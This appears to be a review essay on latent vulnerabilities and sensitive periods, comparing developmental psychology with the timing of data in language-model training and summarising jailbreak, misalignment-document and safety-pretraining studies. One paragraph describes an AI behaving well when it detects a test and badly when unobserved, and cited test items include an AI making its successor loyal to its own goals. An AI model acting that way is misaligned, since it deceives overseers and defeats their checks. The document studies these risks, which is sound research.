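*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides a hard borderline case. The researchers trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Accuracy varied by less than 1% on the standard test but by much more on most of the stress tests, which used less familiar kinds of sentence. Some models had a hidden weakness that others lacked, even though all had trained on the same data. Researchers who compared only one exposed model with one unexposed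 model could easily blame the exposure for a difference that arose by chance.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues found the same problem in safety (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026). They took models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, gave them all the same safety training and tested them on prompts designed to get around it. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984). For models from different runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811, only slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on different data.

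The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation between models, though this estimate is imprecise (12% to 70%). The pretraining run accounted for another 32%. The overall failure rate is therefore a better outcome for this test than failure on a few chosen prompts, and each condition needs several pretraining runs. Lu and colleagues repeated the later stages with three seeds, but their main comparison started from a single early checkpoint. They reproduced the effect in a second model family.

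Forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training, can weaken a model's safety training even when nothing was wrong with the early data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning made four models more harmful, so a drop in safety after fine-tuning is not by itself evidence of a latent vulnerability.

The experiment by Lu and colleagues is a borderline case. Both models forgot some of their refusals, and the early text explains only the 8.2-point gap between them. It is also debatable which model was "exposed". If ordinary web text is the norm, the web-text model has no special weakness, and the safety text gave the other model some protection. Four other kinds of text gave little or no protection, which supports this interpretation.

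Chance also affects forgetting. In the most extreme case in the fine-tuning study, five versions of one small model that differed only in random seed had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. If all four conditions in the formal test varied that much, researchers would need about 30 models per condition to reliably detect a 4-point interaction. The variation is probably smaller when failures are rare, but one model per condition would rarely be enough.

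Visible misalignment does not meet the latency condition, because the model already behaves badly in ordinary tests. This applies to much of the work that uses language models to study mental disorders. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two open models to choose depressed or paranoid responses to everyday situations. For example, a depressed response to a party invitation was to stay away for fear of bringing everyone down. Each training set had 1,000 examples, and the models learned to answer with only the number of the chosen response.

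The table shows how much probability versions of one model, Qwen-2.5-14B, then gave to disordered answers on two standard questionnaires.

| Training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Negative choices in general | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |

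The high depression score is not very specific, since training on negative choices in general produced almost the same score. The low paranoia score after depression training is better evidence of a distinct pattern. Another model wrote the training examples and no clinician checked them, so they may reflect stereotypes of the disorders. The patterns also appeared without any later stress. To study latency, researchers could retrain these models until their scores returned to normal, apply a stress, and compare them with models that never had the depressed or paranoid training.

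A model that lacks a capability can look vulnerable because it fails a task under stress, or look safe because it is too weak to carry out a harmful request. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish between an ability, which is what a model can do when asked, and a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. A latent vulnerability in safety usually concerns disposition, so researchers should check that the exposed and unexposed models can do the task equally well. Askin and colleagues take a useful precaution by counting an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent.

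Deliberate concealment is harder to rule out. A model might behave well because it detects signs of a test, then behave badly when nobody appears to be checking. If researchers count that change as the stress, all four failure rates could match those of a latent vulnerability. Schulz and Scheuber describe how neuropsychologists handle a similar problem in people. On a memory test with two options per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. For a model, researchers could keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test. A large change in behaviour would suggest concealment, although the model might have learned to respond to those signs without aiming to deceive.

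A failure under stress should count as a latent vulnerability only if the stress could plausibly occur in use and models not exposed to the early data mostly cope with it. *Model Medicine* (2026), which proposes a medical-style framework for diagnosing AI models, warns against treating behaviour under extreme stress as a disorder, and gives the example of an irregular heartbeat that appears only when doctors push a healthy heart to its limits. One of its conditions for calling a model's behaviour a disorder is that the behaviour continues outside the setting that set it off. That condition is too strict here, because a backdoor can be dangerous even if it appears only with its trigger.

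### Limits of the developmental analogy

The psychological terms have rough counterparts in models, but each match is incomplete.

| Term | Counterpart in a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Diathesis | A difference in the weights caused by early data | People can inherit a diathesis, while a model trained from scratch starts with random weights |
| Stress | Unfamiliar input or further training | Unfamiliar input does not itself change the weights, while a stressful event can change a person's body |
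| Latency | Normal results until the stress arrives | A person keeps developing in the meantime, while a stored model stays the same |
| Sensitive period | A stage when the same data have a larger or more lasting effect | Engineers set the training schedule and can change it |

A child's brain matures partly on a biological timetable, whereas a model's weights change only when someone trains it. Engineers control the size of those changes by setting the learning rate. If early data had an unusually large effect because the learning rate was high, raising the rate later might make the model that sensitive to new data again.

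Models also have no stress hormones. In people, very different threats can activate the same hormonal system, so early neglect could plausibly increase sensitivity to a later bereavement. Models have no equivalent system linking stresses such as an unfamiliar language and further training on medical advice. Researchers therefore have to show that an exposure makes a model vulnerable to several kinds of stress, and cannot infer this from its vulnerability to one.

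Similar learning curves are not enough to support the comparison with childhood. Shah and Varma (2025) note in *The potential – and the pitfalls* that models read far more words than any child hears, while children also learn through their senses and bodies. They warn that an apparent developmental stage may only reflect the order of the training data. If the harder documents come late, for example, a model could seem to mature just because the text got harder. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) add in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that even a close match between a model's progress and a child's is only a correlation. They recommend changing the data order or the training method and checking whether development changes as the theory predicts.

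Models are well suited to such experiments. The Bucharest trial could randomly assign foster care but not the neglect that came before it. With a model, researchers can assign the early exposure itself and repeat the training with one thing changed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new pretraining runs of small models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, along with about 7,000 saved checkpoints. Researchers can also copy a finished model exactly and apply the stress to only one copy.

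Repeating a pretraining run is less exact than copying a finished model. Chang and colleagues reran one of their pretraining runs with the same data, starting weights and data order, but on their own hardware and software. The new models' weaknesses resembled the original's only slightly more than those of a model trained from a different seed did. Two reruns on the same hardware and software differed from each other about as much. Tiny differences in the order of calculations can evidently grow over a long run, so even a carefully controlled comparison needs repeated runs to separate the effect of the exposure from chance.

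Using models to learn about human disorders requires even more evidence. GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rise after it reads a story about a traumatic event, but its training text already describes how frightened people answer such questions. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or tried to put them into similar conditions. The usual comparison was with an exact copy that had not had the experience in question, but none of the studies ruled out that the machine was only extrapolating from descriptions of people. That objection matters less for latent vulnerability, which does not require the model to share any process with a human mind. An answer learned from a story can still be harmful, and comparison with unexposed models can show whether the early data made it more likely under stress.

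## Sensitive periods in brains and neural networks

A critical period is the extreme form of a sensitive period. A brain that misses normal input during a critical period never develops normally, even if the input arrives later. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (Voss, 2013) uses the standard example, the experiments on kittens that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in the early 1960s.

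Hubel and Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens shut for at least a month. When they opened it and recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, over 98% did not respond to that eye. Later experiments showed that kittens became susceptible early in the fourth week after birth, stayed highly susceptible for about three weeks and then became less so until the end of the third month. Closing an eye for three or four days in this period caused a lasting loss. An adult cat whose eye stayed shut for a year showed no such loss, according to *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically*.

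Closing both eyes from birth did less damage than closing one, and more than half of the neurons still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the eyes compete for neurons, so an open eye takes over neurons that a closed eye would otherwise have kept. The limits of the critical period now look less sharp than they once did. Researchers have found similar changes in older rodents, and *Molecular mechanisms of experience-dependent plasticity in visual cortex* reports a consensus that the period is an especially sensitive phase.

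The timing of visual deprivation also matters in humans. *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* describes people born with dense cataracts in both eyes, who lacked normal sight for their first three to eight months. They were later much worse at combining many small movements into one overall motion than people who lost their sight between 8 and 57 months of age.

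Some of this damage appears only years later. In a sleeper effect, early blindness harms an ability that normally develops later in childhood, such as some aspects of face processing. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* summarises the usual explanation, which is that early vision builds structures the later ability depends on. *Brief Postnatal Visual Deprivation Triggers Long-Lasting Interactive Structural and Functional Reorganization* reports unusual cortical thickness in adults who had regained their sight by nine months of age, although the researchers measured them only once. A sleeper effect resembles a latent vulnerability, except that normal growth is enough to reveal it, without any stress.

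### Timing of childhood maltreatment

The evidence is much less consistent for maltreatment and mental health. Khan, McCormack and colleagues (2015), in *Childhood Maltreatment, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation*, asked 560 young American adults about ten types of maltreatment in each year of childhood. Emotional abuse at age 14 was the best predictor of ever having had major depression, specifically abuse by peers for women and non-verbal abuse for men. This abuse predicted depression better than the number of types of maltreatment experienced.

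Many earlier studies had found that risk rises with the number of types of abuse a child suffers, which suggests that harm simply accumulates. Khan and colleagues point out that a sensitive period could produce the same pattern, because a child who suffers more types is more likely to suffer the most harmful one at the most harmful age.

In *Critical windows*, Otten, Schalinski and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in a representative sample of 2,466 German adults. Emotional abuse between the ages of 10 and 16 was important for disorders such as depression and anxiety in women, as was abuse at 13 and 14 in men. But the number of types of maltreatment a person had experienced mattered more than abuse of any one type at almost any age.

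Both studies link abuse in early adolescence to later depression or related disorders, which gives little support to the idea that the earliest experiences matter most. However, Otten and colleagues left out the years before age four because adults remember them poorly. Results from other studies differ on which ages matter, and a 2022 review by Schaefer, Cheng and Dunn found no consistent sensitive periods.

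The number of possible comparisons is part of the problem. Otten and colleagues tested 60 combinations of maltreatment type and age (four types at each of 15 ages), separately for two groups of disorders in each sex. Some combinations were very rare. For example, only four women reported sexual abuse at age eight.

Both studies also relied on adults' memories. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 studies of 25,471 people that compared such memories with information collected during childhood. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, 52% of people with recorded maltreatment did not report it later, and 56% of those who reported it had no matching record. These figures concern only whether maltreatment happened, and the exact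 year is probably even harder to remember.

Errors in recall may not be random. *Psycho‐social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures* notes that recalled and recorded maltreatment have different associations with mental illness. Recall errors could therefore create an apparent sensitive period as well as hide a real one.

### Blurred images in neural networks

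Researchers can control timing exactly in a neural network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained the network on blurred images until epoch N (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then on clear images for another 160 epochs. The comparison network trained only on clear images, for 160 epochs.

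If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as the comparison network. In a second experiment, the researchers blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, when the network was learning fastest, rather than at the very start of training. It did little or no damage when it began much later.

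The type of early data mattered too. Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Pure random noise did lasting damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that they have no fine detail. If so, misleading early data can do more lasting damage than uninformative early data.

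They link the sensitive period to the Fisher information in the weights, which measures how much the network's predictions would change if the weights changed slightly. They estimate the total as

tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to label y for image x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. E is the average over the training images, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

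This quantity rose sharply early in training, then fell once accuracy began to level off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. In a normally trained network, most of the information was in the middle layers. In a network trained on blurred images for 100 epochs, the information moved to the higher layers, which handle larger features of the image, and mostly stayed there after training switched to clear images. When the blur ended earlier, the network partly reorganised.

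Achille and colleagues describe this as a loss of "information plasticity". The layer measurements make the explanation plausible, but the two curves are only correlated. Many other things change during the same epochs, including the learning rate.

### Depth and competing pathways

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for critical learning periods in a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A single matrix could compute the same function as all the layers together, but the layered network learns differently.

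They gave the network two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and added their outputs together. Suppose the network needs a total strength of s for some feature of the data, and the pathways currently supply a and b. When all D layers of a pathway are equally strong, the equations reduce, apart from a constant, to

da/dt = D × a^(2 − 2/D) × (s − a − b)

The last factor is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways, so both stop growing once they together supply s. With one layer, the middle factor equals 1, and a head start makes no difference. With more layers, the middle factor is larger for the stronger pathway. If pathway A is 10 times as strong as pathway B, it grows 10 times as fast with two layers and about 32 times as fast with four.

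In simulations of four-layer networks, blocking B for the first 150 epochs allowed A to learn every feature. Blocking B from epoch 400 affected only features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it from epoch 750 had almost no effect. This resembles the competition between a kitten's eyes, but it occurs without a biological clock.

A second set of experiments measured errors on new data. The networks filled in a 100-by-100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. They trained first on a table made from ten underlying patterns, then on one made from five. Deeper networks that had trained for a long time on the first table filled in the second less accurately, because they kept extra patterns that still fitted the known entries. A one-layer network did not show this effect.

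The damage disappeared when the networks had at least 3,000 known entries, and did not occur when the first table was simpler than the second. Early training is therefore harmful here only if it leaves a solution that the later data cannot rule out. Language models have many layers, but they also train on enormous amounts of text, so this result does not settle whether they would have the same problem.

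### The role of the learning rate

The learning rate in the original blur experiment fell by 3% every epoch, which complicates the result. After 100 epochs of blur, it was about 5% of its starting value (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Every network then got 160 epochs of clear images, but those that had seen blur for longer made much smaller corrections in that time.

Achille and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on a falling learning rate by repeating the experiment with a constant one. The critical period lasted longer but had a similar shape, so a falling rate is not necessary. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports similar patterns with a constant rate and with several different starting rates. However, the constant rate in the original study was 0.001, one-fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so that experiment cannot show whether larger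 corrections after the blur would have repaired the damage.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this directly. He first reproduced the loss of accuracy in another image network, ResNet-18. Resetting the learning rate to its original value when the blur ended restored almost all of the lost accuracy, and higher restart rates led to better recovery. He also trained networks first on only 1,000 clear images, which lowered their final accuracy too. In those networks, the reset restored all of the lost accuracy.

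The most likely explanation is that early learning causes the damage and the training schedule largely determines how much of it lasts. The constant-rate results are evidence against the schedule being the only cause. In Pawlak's result, the networks could still recover nearly all of the lost accuracy, which is evidence against a critical period in the strict sense, so "sensitive period" is the better term.

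This matters for language models because their learning rates vary widely between stages. Raising the rate again for midtraining could help undo early effects. Reinforcement learning uses much lower rates, so an early effect might survive that stage even if larger updates could have removed it.

### Learning a second language

People usually find a second language harder to master if they start after childhood, and those who start late rarely forget their first. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show the same pattern. The researchers trained small GPT-2 and RoBERTa models from scratch on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start. Others went through the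 German or Finnish text six times before seeing any English.

Unlike people, the models that started English late learned it as well as those that had alternated between languages from the start, or better. Also unlike people, models that learned English first and then German or Finnish forgot almost all of their English. Training on the first language for 48 passes instead of six did not prevent substantial forgetting.

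The researchers then reduced the models' plasticity artificially. When training on the second language began, they added a penalty for changing the weights:

total loss = second-language loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is larger for weights that mattered more to the first language, as measured by Fisher information, and λ sets its overall strength. Models trained with this penalty kept much of their first language and learned the second less well, which is closer to the human pattern. Reduced plasticity can therefore produce both effects, but in these models it came from the penalty rather than from ordinary training.

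However, Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate for the second language. This is standard practice in fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that it may have made the models artificially plastic. Pawlak's result makes this a serious possibility. A fairer test would compare models with and without the restart.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in how the early task relates to the later one. Blur gives the network a degraded version of its later task, whereas learning a first language can help it learn a second. Kleinman and colleagues' tables suggest that this relationship matters a great deal.

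Speech models gave a similar result. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on recordings of adults talking to young children. Models that started English later generally told its sounds apart as well as, or better than, those that started earlier. But none matched models trained only on English, and the shortfall was largest when training on the first language had been brief. Early exposure can evidently leave a lasting deficit even in models that don't show the human pattern, in which later learners tend to do worse.

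### From a visible deficit to a latent one

The blurred networks make more errors on ordinary, clear test images. Their deficit is lasting and visible, so it is not a latent vulnerability.

Pawlak also found a problem that is easier to miss. When he blurred only some categories of image, overall accuracy stayed high, but the networks often confused those categories with the others. Restarting the learning rate helped less in this case. Still, no stress is needed to reveal the problem, since it shows up when each category's accuracy is measured on clear images.

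The two-pathway network comes closer to a latent vulnerability. Blocking one pathway early changed where the network stored its features, but the network always learned the same overall function, so its outputs would look normal. If later stress disabled pathway A, a network that had stored everything there because of an early block would lose all of it, while a normally trained one would keep roughly half.

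Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, measured a hidden difference of this kind. To imitate children adopted abroad, they trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. In the main example, models switched from German to French ended with 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French. The switched models' accuracy in German fell to about what a model could reach by ignoring the audio.

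When the researchers trained both groups on German, the models with early German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the other group (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%). They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had begun with English, so the advantage did not come only from having learned an earlier language. Replacing the first layers of the early-German models with those of French-only models removed much of the advantage.

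The learning rate never fell during these experiments, so the models' German did not survive merely because later updates were too small. German is a useful ability rather than a weakness, but the same method could test for a vulnerability if the early data contained harmful behaviour and the researchers measured how quickly it returned. The experiments also provide little evidence about a sensitive period, because German always came first and no comparison group was trained on the same amount of it later.

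Researchers could adapt the blur experiment to test for latent vulnerabilities by starting with Pawlak's restarted networks, because their accuracy has almost recovered. They would continue training on clear images until the early-blur networks were as accurate as the comparison networks. They would then measure how much each group's error rate rose under the same stress, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera or further training on new categories. A third group, trained on blurred images later, would show whether the timing of the blur mattered.

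The result could depend on which stress researchers test. Networks that saw blurred images early in training might cope better with out-of-focus photographs but worse with objects that differ only in fine texture. Researchers who tested only out-of-focus photographs could conclude that early blur was protective.

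## Whether the timing of pretraining data changes later safety

Two 2026 studies varied when safety-related text appeared in language models' training. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems at three different points. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues) varied how long a model trained before safety data was added.

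### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The web contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn to expect AI systems to act this way, then do so itself when a prompt gives it the role of an AI system. In 2025, Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice and colleagues tested the idea with four versions of their 6.9-billion-weight model, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. The first received the ordinary data. For the second, they used a keyword list to remove text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus. The last two received the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations making good choices for one model and bad choices for the other. The synthetic documents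 imitated forms such as news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from material on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers generated synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. The textbook questions were used to test whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the documents.

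Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45% of its answers to the article questions. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model with added misalignment documents and 9% for the model with added alignment documents. On the held-out textbook questions, the rate was 40% for both the ordinary model and the model with misalignment documents, 22% for the filtered model and 6% for the model with alignment documents. The misalignment documents therefore had no measurable effect outside the scenarios they described.

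The filtering result suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But the keyword list also removed neutral writing about software, science and military technology, so the stories about bad AI may explain only part of the change.

The two-option format makes some of these scores hard to interpret. The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders, so a model that ignored the question would score 50%. A score of 45% could therefore reflect either poor understanding or a tendency to misbehave. The ordinary model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position, which pulls its score towards 50%. A score of 9% is much more informative, though Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing from a list is very different from carrying out a long task with real tools.

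The benefit also depended on documents that resembled the test. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked far less well.

### Throughout, in midtraining or at the very end

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained further models, adding synthetic documents either only in midtraining or only in an extra phase of one billion tokens at the end. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after identical post-training. The figures for after post-training come from tests without a system prompt (a standing instruction about how to behave).

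| Added documents | Synthetic tokens | Before, article | Before, held-out | After, article | After, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| None, AI text filtered out | 0 | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misalignment, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misalignment, very end | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
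| Alignment, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Alignment, very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

Before post-training, late documents had the largest effect. Half a billion tokens of misalignment text at the very end raised the held-out rate to 67.9%, while eleven times as much spread through training left it at the baseline. Guessing would give a rate of about 50%, so it can't explain this increase. Misalignment documents can evidently affect a model's behavior in unfamiliar scenarios, at least when they arrive late.

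However, more than the timing changed. The synthetic documents made up 1% of midtraining but half of the final phase, and concentrated text may have more effect than the same text thinly spread. The researchers also raised the learning rate again for the final phase.

Comparing "throughout" with "midtraining only" avoids both problems, because these models received the same amount and concentration of synthetic text in midtraining. They were meant to differ only in the 5 billion synthetic tokens that the "throughout" model received earlier. Before post-training, the "throughout" model's misalignment rate was 16 points lower on the article questions and 20 points lower on the held-out ones, even though it had seen more misalignment documents. If exposure simply added up, its rate would be expected to be higher.

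Part of this gap arose during midtraining. The "throughout" model's rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps, about 8.4 billion tokens, even though the share of misalignment documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their set-up and have no explanation for the drop.

Post-training shrank most of the differences, especially those from documents added late. With alignment documents at the very end of pretraining, the model was 44 points below the baseline before post-training and 20 points below it afterwards. With alignment documents throughout, the gap went from 36 points to 22. This could mean that the effect of early exposure lasts better, or just that the effect of more documents does. The advantage also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, both models chose the misaligned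 action 9% of the time on the article questions.

Adding early alignment documents to the midtraining ones lowered the rate after post-training from 24.2% to 13.2%. Surprisingly, adding early misalignment documents also lowered it, from 44.6% to 26.9%. The pattern was the same on the held-out questions. If early documents worked mainly by giving the model an example to imitate, the two kinds should have moved the rate in opposite directions.

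The differences between conditions could plausibly be due to chance, because each condition had only one training run. The paper's standard errors, mostly one or two points, measure variation between eight ways of presenting the questions. They leave out variation between pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues found to be large for safety. This is less of a problem for the late-only models because they started from the baseline's own pretraining checkpoint. The "throughout" models came from separate runs, so chance is most likely to affect the comparison that is most informative about early data.

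### Starting safety data at different times

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They started each model on safe text only and added safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. The safety data included harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant declined harmful requests. In one version, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag.

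SafeBeam is a cautious way of generating text that relies on the tag. The system drafts ten continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards those most likely to lead to the tag. Ordinary sampling does not use the tag and picks each token from the ten most probable ones.

The researchers measured how often the models produced harmful answers after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These problems are unrelated to safety, so the last measurement tests whether benign training weakens what the models learned earlier.

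With ordinary sampling, the base models first given safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, and the one that never received any was the least safe. The results after instruction tuning were similar. With SafeBeam, introducing safety data from the start of pretraining gave the best results at all three stages.

It is less clear which start was best with ordinary sampling after the mathematics fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues give 20% to 60% in their abstract, 0% or 20% in the graph's caption, and roughly 20% in their discussion of the results. A start at 20% is consistent with all three. Whether 0% or 60% did better is uncertain, which matters because those two schedules differ most in how much early safety data they include.

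The best schedule also varied with the type of attack. When the researchers used an automated method to find strings of text that break a model's safeguards, starting at 20% or 60% gave the most protection with SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference to protection against these attacks.

A later start also means less safety data. The mix included safety data for 600 billion tokens when it started at 0%, 480 billion when it started at 20% and 240 billion when it started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That is a good answer if the objection assumes that more safety data is always better. But an intermediate amount could be best, and then changing the amount alone could produce the same pattern. A better test would give every model the same amount of safety data in a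 block of fixed length and change only when the block starts.

In every schedule, safety data also stayed in the mix from when it was introduced until pretraining finished. The experiment can therefore show whether early safety data adds anything to later safety data, but not whether early data would have a lasting effect without it. With ordinary sampling, including safety data in the first 20% of pretraining seems to add little and may even do slight harm. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model with a poor grasp of language might learn only shallow rules about safety.

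With SafeBeam, an early start does seem useful. Starting early also made it easier to sort the models' internal activity into safe and harmful text, especially when the data included tags. The researchers think the link between the tag and harmful content becomes more reliable with longer training. This is plausible, but a model that starts at 0% of pretraining also sees the most tagged examples, so it is again hard to separate the effect of timing from that of the amount of tagged data.

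The error bands for ordinary sampling come from generating the answers five times, apparently with one pretraining run per schedule. The effect of timing was already visible in the base models before fine-tuning, so it was not latent. To show that timing changed a model's sensitivity to the mathematics training, the researchers would need to compare how much the rate of harmful answers rose under each schedule, not only the final rates.

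### When bad data helps

The model with only safe data was the least safe, and other researchers have found similar effects. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves the safety of the finished system and sometimes damages it.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of an improvement. The researchers trained models with about a billion weights on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level.

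The models with 4chan text were generally more toxic at first but easier to detoxify. The most effective method was steering, in which researchers find the directions in a model's internal activity that best separate toxic from harmless text, then shift the activity along them while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for replies to ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups and other frequent targets of abuse.

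| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Strong steering raised the 4chan model's error in predicting ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, a larger increase than in the clean model (2.60 to 2.88). Weak steering raised the 4chan model's error only to 2.65 and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. A 4chan share of 10% worked best with steering, while ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15% for both kinds of further training. Larger shares gave less benefit.

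Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has to represent more features of text than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure the overlap for feature i as

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the two features, each with length 1. A value of 0 means that researchers can change feature i without affecting any other. A value of 1 means that it shares a line with another feature, so changing one also changes the other.

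In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled with the others as the researchers added more examples of it. Toxicity is rare in cleaned web text, so a model trained on that text may represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with those of harmless subjects. Training on more toxic text could reduce this overlap and give researchers a more distinct direction for steering the model.

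Measurements on the larger models support this. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity detected toxicity better in the model with 25% 4chan text. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but classifiers reached high accuracy on more of the model's components, and steering acts on the components where accuracy is highest.

The 4chan posts were mixed in throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding them early or late would have worked better. The toxic text is "early" only because it came before the detoxification.

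A similar effect could explain the lower final rate after early misalignment documents. On the held-out questions before post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained on misalignment documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action about as often as the baseline (40.1% against 39.6%). After post-training, it did so 19.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the baseline. This resembles a latent vulnerability in that further training revealed a difference an ordinary test had missed, but here the difference made the model easier to improve.

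Post-training lowered misalignment rates by 22 to 29 points in the models with late misalignment documents, compared with about 10 points in the baseline, so these models were also easier to correct. They started with much higher rates than the baseline, which is why they still ended above it and may also explain some of the larger drop.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's commercial reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers midtrained one copy on 340 million tokens of alignment documents and another on the same amount of misalignment text, and gave a third neither. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

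On questions from Tice and colleagues, the alignment copy did best and the misalignment copy worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where both copies behaved at least as well as the untreated one, and the misalignment copy did better than the alignment copy on one test. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three were about equal on average.

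OpenAI's tentative explanation is that documents about misbehaving AI may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour from fewer examples. Documents about well-behaved AI could do the same, because they usually describe the bad option too.

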